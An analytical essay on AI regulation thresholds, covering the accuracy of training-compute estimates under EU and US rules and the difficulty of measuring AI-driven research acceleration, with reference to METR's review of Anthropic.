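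Providers may estimate their compute by any method. The two most common are multiplying the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilisation, and counting operations from the model's design. Providers must document their assumptions, and the estimate must be accurate, in their best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 0.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup> without breaking the accuracy rule. A model is clearly on one side of the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold only if its reported figure is below 0.77 × 10<sup>25</sup> or above 1.43 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

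A provider could easily exceed that margin by overlooking one of the exclusions. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results, called activations, and recalculate them when needed. Recomputing all of them adds a forward pass for each token, which raises the compute per token from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter, an increase of 33%. Measurements of how busy the chips were would include this extra work, while the formula 6 × N × D would not. The Commission lets providers leave recomputation out, but a provider working from chip-hours has to remember to subtract it.

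### The puzzle of Model H

The Commission's own examples include a much larger gap. An annex to the guidelines estimates the compute of eight unnamed models with around a billion parameters, to justify the 10<sup>23</sup> line. Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters, took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumed a utilisation of 50%, which gives

370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 = 6.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP,

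or 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> as the annex rounds it. That is the highest figure of the eight.

Model H appears to be Llama 3.2 1B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Meta's model card lists the same 370,000 hours on the same type of chip, as well as 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. The other permitted method then gives

6 × 1.23 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 6.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP,

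a tenth as much. One result is well above the 10<sup>23</sup> line and the other is below it.

If the chips were used only to train this model, their utilisation was just 5%. That would be surprisingly low, because a small model needs less communication between chips than a large one. Distillation is a more likely explanation. Meta trained the model to imitate the outputs of two larger ones, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the reported hours may include running them. The 8B model needs about 16 billion FLOP to process a token, more than twice the compute needed to train the 1B model on it. The 70B model needs about 140 billion. If the 8B model processed all 9 trillion tokens and the 70B model a third of them, the total including training would be 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, close to the Commission's estimate. This is a guess, because Meta's card doesn't break the hours down.

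Running the larger models does not directly update the small model's parameters, so the lower figure seems to be the right one for the 10<sup>23</sup> threshold. If the Commission made a mistake, it was probably because it knew the chip-hours but not what the chips had been doing, and so assumed a standard utilisation. Meta could have settled the question from its logs.

This makes little practical difference, since the 10<sup>23</sup> line is only indicative and six of the other seven models are at or above it. But the examples also show that the line is a rough proxy for model size. The Commission chose it to match models with about a billion parameters, yet a model in the annex with 3.8 billion is below it, at 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and one with 600 million is above it, at 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The smaller model used more compute because it was trained on eleven times as many tokens.

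### Inside and outside the company

A provider can check its own logs, but outsiders rely on estimates, which Epoch AI sorts into classes with errors of up to a factor of 3, 10 or 31. If a provider estimates a model's compute at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, twice the European threshold, and the estimate meets the 30% margin, the true figure is at least 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and the model is certainly above the threshold.

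For an outsider, the answer is a probability. Assume that the errors are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve, and that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Each class's factor k describes a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side. The standard deviation in base-10 logarithms is therefore

σ = log k / 1.645

and the chance that the true figure is below 10<sup>25</sup> is

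Φ(−log 2 / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For k = 3, σ is 0.29 and the chance is Φ(−1.04), or 15%.

| Error factor of the class | Chance that a model estimated at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> is below the line | Same, if large models are rarer | Estimate needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 20% | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 10 | 31% | 47% | 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
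| 31 | 37% | 62% | 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The second column assumes that the outsider knows only the estimate. But there are more small models than large ones, so more models could end up at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> through overestimation than through underestimation. The third column assumes that the number of models above a given level halves each time the level rises tenfold. Under that assumption, a model estimated at twice the threshold is more likely to be below it than above it if the estimate is of the least certain class. Other knowledge can raise the odds that the model is above the threshold, for example if the developer owns so many chips that a smaller run would be surprising.

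The Commission can demand information from providers and fine them if they refuse or mislead it, so outside estimates mainly help it decide whom to ask. Even a 30% chance that a model is above the threshold would justify a request for information, though not a fine. Researchers, journalists and rival companies cannot compel providers to answer, so their claims about whether the law covers a particular model deserve much less trust than a provider's documented estimate.

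A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, so it may need a figure that only the original developer has. If the company can neither know nor estimate that figure, the European Commission uses the legal threshold in its place. The limit is then a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for any other. This spares the company from guessing, but it can make the limit much stricter. For a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the limit would drop from 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

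### How many models are above the line?

Epoch AI's list of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, has 33 entries. Another 22 models are probably below that threshold, but Epoch's staff couldn't rule out that they exceed it. If all 22 did, the count would be 55, two-thirds higher.

Many of the 33 models are close to the threshold. Eight, such as Google's video generator Veo 3, have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. Of the other 25, nine have estimates below 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The estimate for Inflection-2 is exactly 10<sup>25</sup>, and the law applies only above that figure. If every estimate were three times too high, 14 of the 25 would drop off the list.

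Random errors would affect the total less than the list of models. If the labels on Epoch AI's estimates correspond to factors of 3, 10 and 31, the same calculation as before suggests that about six of the 25 models are below 10<sup>25</sup>. Six may be an overestimate, because outsiders know more about some models, such as GPT-4, than the labels imply. Some of the 22 uncertain models are probably above the threshold, which would partly offset the six. The total could therefore be nearly right even if a quarter of the named models didn't belong on the list. That would be good enough for a regulator deciding how many staff to hire, but not for one deciding which companies to inspect.

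Growth in such a count is easy to misread because the number rises both when a company releases a model and when researchers estimate the compute of an old one. Moving the 22 uncertain models onto the list would add two-thirds to the count, so an analyst who compared the two versions could report large growth even if no new model had been released. The count also depends on how a model is defined. Epoch AI counts all the variants of Llama 3.1 405B as one model, so a count of releases would be higher. To measure growth, an analyst should take one version of the data and sort the models by release date.

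*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the European line of 10<sup>25</sup> by the end of 2028, three to nine times as many as Epoch AI had found by mid-2025. It also forecasts 45 to 148 models above the American line of 10<sup>26</sup> by the same date. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> by the start of 2027, which is compatible with that forecast if the number grows by a factor of 1.5 to 5 over the next two years. But forecasts that draw on similar data are not independent, and a single revision can change the count they start from. For example, Epoch AI's likely range for Claude Opus 4 extends to both sides of the American line.

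### A fixed number with a changing meaning

A compute threshold would be a poor measure of risk even if every provider reported its compute exactly, because compute does not itself cause harm. Legislators use it as a proxy for what a model can do, and the European Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy.

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability because they find more efficient methods. If the compute needed for a given result falls 2.83-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model trained with a fixed amount of compute can match one that would have needed over 30% more about three months earlier. After 2.2 years the difference reaches a factor of 10, as large as the error in a middling outside estimate. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and would have been above the European threshold. If efficiency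 has improved 2.83-fold a year since then, a developer could match it today with about 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The rate is uncertain, but at any plausible value the change soon exceeds the error in a provider's own estimate.

Distillation weakens the link further. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that Llama 3.2 1B learned from, used 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about 95 times the formula's figure for the smaller model. Under the Commission's rules, none of that compute counts towards the smaller model's total. Distillation doesn't make a model with 1 billion parameters dangerous, but the same technique works for larger models. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that tried to address this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. That would have replaced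 one measurement problem with another, since outsiders can rarely prove which model another one learned from.

Compute used after training does not count toward the threshold either. On SRE-Bench, the reverse-engineering test, allowing four attempts instead of one raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 13 points without further training. A criminal or a company willing to pay for more attempts gets a more capable system than you would expect from its training compute.

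The clearest evidence against the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold comes from Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would not be frontier models under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and the safety framework that the bill requires would not have to cover them. Better measurement would not fix this, since the figure already comes from the developer.

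### Compute as a first filter

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer knows how much compute a model will use before training it, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. A company plans how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can tell a regulator in advance that a model will cross the threshold, as European law requires. The threshold is also easy to apply. A small firm can multiply parameters by tokens in a minute and learn that its model is below it, which costs far less than a full set of safety tests.

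A large training run is also hard for a newcomer to hide. To reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, a developer needs about 3,300 H100s, or about 33,000 for 10<sup>26</sup>. Someone has to sell or rent those chips and supply them with electricity. The companies that matter most could hide a run more easily. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, so a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have occupied less than 0.2% of its chips for three months, which outsiders could not spot from satellite pictures or power bills.

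How much measurement errors matter depends on what happens to a misclassified model. EU law allows correction in both directions, because a provider can contest its classification and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. But a provider remains subject to the extra duties until the Commission accepts its arguments, and the Commission can designate only models it knows about. Even with these limits, a threshold that starts an inquiry can tolerate a good deal of error.

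The July version of the FRONTIER Act is less flexible. A model below 10<sup>26</sup> operations is not a frontier model, however dangerous it is. The bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold but not lower it, and would require the official to consider advances in algorithms and hardware. It defines catastrophic risk by a fixed level of harm, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Greater efficiency lets developers reach a given level of danger with less compute, which would call for a lower threshold that the official would have no power to set.

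Europe has the opposite problem. Its law targets models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, a standard that rises with the frontier. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a threshold fixed at 10<sup>25</sup> will cover more and more models that are far behind the frontier. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technological developments make it necessary, and the forecast growth in the number of covered models is a strong argument for raising it. The argument is weaker if Europeans mainly fear a fixed level of danger, since a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2025 will be just as dangerous in 2028, even if better models exist by then.

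A threshold could also move automatically. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considers a rule that covers every model within a factor of 10 of the largest training run so far, and forecasts that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Legislators would not have to update the number, but every developer's obligations would depend on a figure that another company may keep secret. Epoch AI's largest known run is 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. If the disputed reports of a run of 10<sup>27</sup> at xAI are right, the threshold would be 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer with a model at 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> could measure its own compute perfectly and still not know whether the law applied.

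### David Sacks's objection

Anthropic's draft bill has prompted a public dispute over where to set the compute threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked in October whether 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP was still the frontier. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), described the draft as a translation of the company's policy ideas into legislative language, shared with a small number of congressional offices.

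Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the cutoff is about a hundredth of the roughly 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP of leading models. He warned that smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for more advanced systems, a cost large companies could absorb more easily.

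The factor of 100 is probably too high for many leading models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 is about 50 times above the line, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models are less than 10 times above it, if they are above it at all. Some of these models advanced the frontier, so 10<sup>25</sup> is a much better guess at where the frontier begins than Sacks suggests.

He has a stronger point about the word "eventually". A run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising by about 50% a year, the cost will fall to around $4 million in three years. So far, though, the threshold has mostly covered large companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi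 oil company Aramco, as well as the younger firms Mistral and Inflection.

Raising the compute threshold is a clumsy way to protect small firms, because it also exempts efficient models made by rich ones. A revenue or spending test protects small firms directly, and accountants can measure both amounts far more precisely than anyone outside a company can measure its FLOP. The FRONTIER Act includes such a test, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also added a revenue threshold for frontier developers. With small firms exempted this way, Congress could keep the compute threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and cover more of the important models. Raising it to 10<sup>27</sup>, the level Sacks associates with the frontier, would exempt every model on Epoch AI's list.

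## Do thresholds based on measured capability or research speed work better?

Thresholds based on what a model can do, or on how much AI speeds up research, are more closely related to the danger than compute thresholds, but companies measure these quantities later and far less precisely. A developer can estimate a training run's compute to within 30% before the run begins. METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

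### Where companies draw the line

A capability threshold imposes obligations once a model can do something dangerous. Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets one for AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

The policy also has a threshold for automated research, since AI that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of 5. "Dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold. This requires Anthropic to observe or expect capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in its best stretch without such help, measured over at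 least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly be a substantial cause of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year.

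Other developers have set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its critical level for self-improvement at either a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or an AI agent better than human research scientists. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 gave the example of progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate. A company that had doubled its pace would have met Google's example but fallen far short of OpenAI's fivefold speedup.

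The definitions also change. Anthropic revised its research threshold in April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July version made clear that steady progress does not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The threshold for novel biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's models may already give significant help but do not meet the new definition. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about, which may well be true. But if a threshold has changed, a statement that a model is below it can't be compared with an earlier one, just as the Census Bureau's old and new figures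 for AI use can't be joined into one series.

### Tests, surveys and slopes

A company can use a test to show that a model is below a threshold only while the model still fails the test, so this evidence runs out as the model approaches the threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated and no longer register gains. Saturation hides further improvement, which makes growth look too slow, but it also leaves a model's upper limit uncertain, which can make growth look too fast. Understanding AI, a newsletter, pointed out that the apparent acceleration around Claude Opus 4.6 might have been a statistical artefact for this reason. A perfect score also doesn't prove that a model can replace a researcher, because the tests consist of well-defined tasks.

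Anthropic also asks its staff how much faster AI makes them. To compare their answers with the threshold, someone has to convert personal speed into overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the two differ. If training compute keeps growing at its usual pace, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. In Anthropic's example, compute would contribute 3-fold growth to the 81-fold gain and algorithms the other 27-fold, or three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power takes 3<sup>2</sup>, or nine, times as much labour. On these assumptions,

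pace of progress = (1 + √L) / 2

where L is the factor by which AI multiplies researchers' labour, and a pace of 1 is normal.

| Measure at Anthropic | Reported factor | Pace of progress it would imply |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users' median estimate, from a system card | 2 | 1.2 |
| Staff estimate for Mythos | 4 | 1.5 |
| Code merged per engineer, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2024 | 8 | 1.9 |
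| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |

All four factors are probably too high. The first comes from a forum comment, *wunan's Shortform*, in which wunan also suspects that the figure is inflated. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the second to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in one, and considers that very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The last figure comes from informal emoji polls on the messaging service Slack.

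The square root reduces these errors, but they can still matter. If staff overestimated their speed-up threefold in October, L was 4 instead of 12, and the implied pace falls from 2.2 to 1.5, well below the threshold. The formula also doesn't account for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones. For this reason, Cotra raises the labour needed for a doubling to about tenfold.

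Small surveys have more basic faults. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey to argue that automated research posed very little risk. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on other evidence. A controlled trial would be better than a survey, but developers increasingly refuse to work without AI, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

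The slope of a capability index can be calculated without asking for anyone's opinion. Anthropic fits one line to its models' scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. With this method, a single jump can look like lasting acceleration. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, apart from a single jump of 7 points in the middle of the last year. A line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year has a slope of 25.5 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier slope, even though progress was just as fast after the jump as before.

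A slope also takes time to measure. Suppose the true rate rises from 15 to 29 points a year and each score has a random error of about 2 points. With three models spread over six months, the 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old is about 1.2 to 2.7. With seven models over a full year, it narrows to about 1.6 to 2.2, but by then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in nearly two years at the old rate.

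### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the most thorough attempt so far to measure research acceleration inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they did not ask to try the unreleased models.

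METR's published ratio of 1.9 is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The ratio compares growth after October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Its 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Varying the assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gives a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

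Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it much harder to argue that Claude Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. An analyst could make that argument using public models alone. A jump could still explain part of the rise. When dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a separate jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one.

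METR got a lower ratio, 1.4, with models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If Anthropic's earlier scores had risen too slowly, the old slope would be too flat and the ratio for its models too high.

Even a perfectly measured slope would not show why progress sped up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Its 80% guess for AI's share was for October 2026, and it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos, notes that Anthropic had attributed that model's jump to human work without giving details.

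*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. At that time, AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic just benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. The public data fit this explanation about as well as they fit METR's. Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for preferring its own explanation.

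METR could not publish most of its best evidence because it had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It could only disclose that there were redactions and describe where they mattered. News reports left out more detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that METR had limited the claim to well-specified tasks.

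### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa, and gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

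The figure of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, while the interval around METR's later estimate ran from 21% below that estimate to 47% above it. No available measurement could show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The August report had understated the acceleration by reporting an uncertain estimate as a plain "no".

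Anthropic changed its answer within three months. In early November, it said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

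That distinction matters because the observed figures fall slightly short of a doubling. If AI caused 80% of the increase in the index's growth from 15 to 29 points a year, growth without AI would have been about 18 points, and 29 is 1.6 times that. (The AI Futures Project got 1.7 by adding AI's share of the increase to the old rate instead.) The policy requires a doubling by both comparisons, so on METR's central numbers Anthropic had not quite observed one. Cotra's conclusion is still reasonable, since the intervals extend well above 2 and the policy's wording is "observe or expect".

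The word "expect" lets a company act before the evidence is complete, which partly makes up for the delay in measuring a slope. But an expectation is a forecast, which is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. The same wording was already in force in August, when Anthropic considered it plausible that it was above the line and publicly said that it was not. The measured pace had barely changed by November, and the main change was in how the company interpreted it.

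Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop development. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if capabilities outran safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The July policy calls for security research, central records of all AI development and outside review. Anthropic would delay development only in certain cases, for example if it had a clear lead over its competitors and could not show that catastrophic risk was contained. Since the immediate consequences are mostly more work and more disclosure, declaring the threshold crossed too early would do far less harm than declaring it too late.

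### Using compute to schedule the tests

Compute and capability thresholds have complementary weaknesses, so a sensible policy would use compute to decide when to test a model and the test results to decide what to do about it. Anthropic used to do something similar under its 2024 policy, which required a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements to a finished model.

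Tracking training compute would not have revealed the acceleration METR found, because faster growth in compute did not cause it. Effective compute also accounts for better algorithms, but to measure it, a company has to know how fast its algorithms are improving. In Anthropic's example of ninefold annual growth, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months. If growth were twice as fast, it would take 3.8 months, so a company that hadn't noticed the acceleration would test far too late. A fixed maximum interval between tests, such as three months, limits this delay. Compute records are still useful, because METR needed them to rule out the simplest alternative to its explanation.

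### Margins below the line

A company can also act before its measurements reach the threshold. Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold buffer between the tests and the dangerous capability. The company dropped this requirement in 2024, arguing that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

That is a fair objection to the number 6, though greater uncertainty is normally a reason for a wider margin. A stronger objection is that a fixed margin runs out sooner when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months, but at double that rate it lasts less than five. Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, so at the faster rate a model could use up the entire buffer between two reports.

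METR's interval gives a rough idea of the margin that a threshold based on research speed needs. Its upper end is 1.47 times the estimate. With errors of that size, a company that wanted to be fairly sure of catching a true doubling would have to act at a measured ratio of about 1.4. That threshold would also produce false alarms, including one for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. False alarms would be tolerable if crossing this lower threshold led only to light requirements, such as testing more often and contacting an outside reviewer. Anthropic's policy suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder requirements may be sensible, but does not set any.

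### Outside measurement

A company bound by a capability threshold usually also runs the tests, chooses the index and decides whether it has crossed the threshold. In its reviews, METR found a miscounted answer, a weak survey and a misleading "not yet", which is a good reason to have someone outside the company check.

Outside reviewers still depend on the company they review. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information and redact its findings. METR took no payment but received free tokens for its analysis, and it lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the other companies that have given it access and tokens. An evaluator that needs companies to keep giving it access has some reason to be lenient, although METR's published criticism suggests that it mostly hasn't been.

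Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a risk report covers a model above the research threshold and has significant redactions. The company decides whether a model is above the threshold. A declaration based on future models leaves it unclear whether any current model is above the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, can also demand a review, but The Next Web reports that it had not done so for the August report.

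Full publication has a drawback. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them would encourage the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. Showing them to a government body with the power to demand them would avoid this, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. But officials would probably not get a precise answer. METR saw the unredacted evidence, and neither its researchers nor Anthropic's could confidently choose between several plausible interpretations of much of it.
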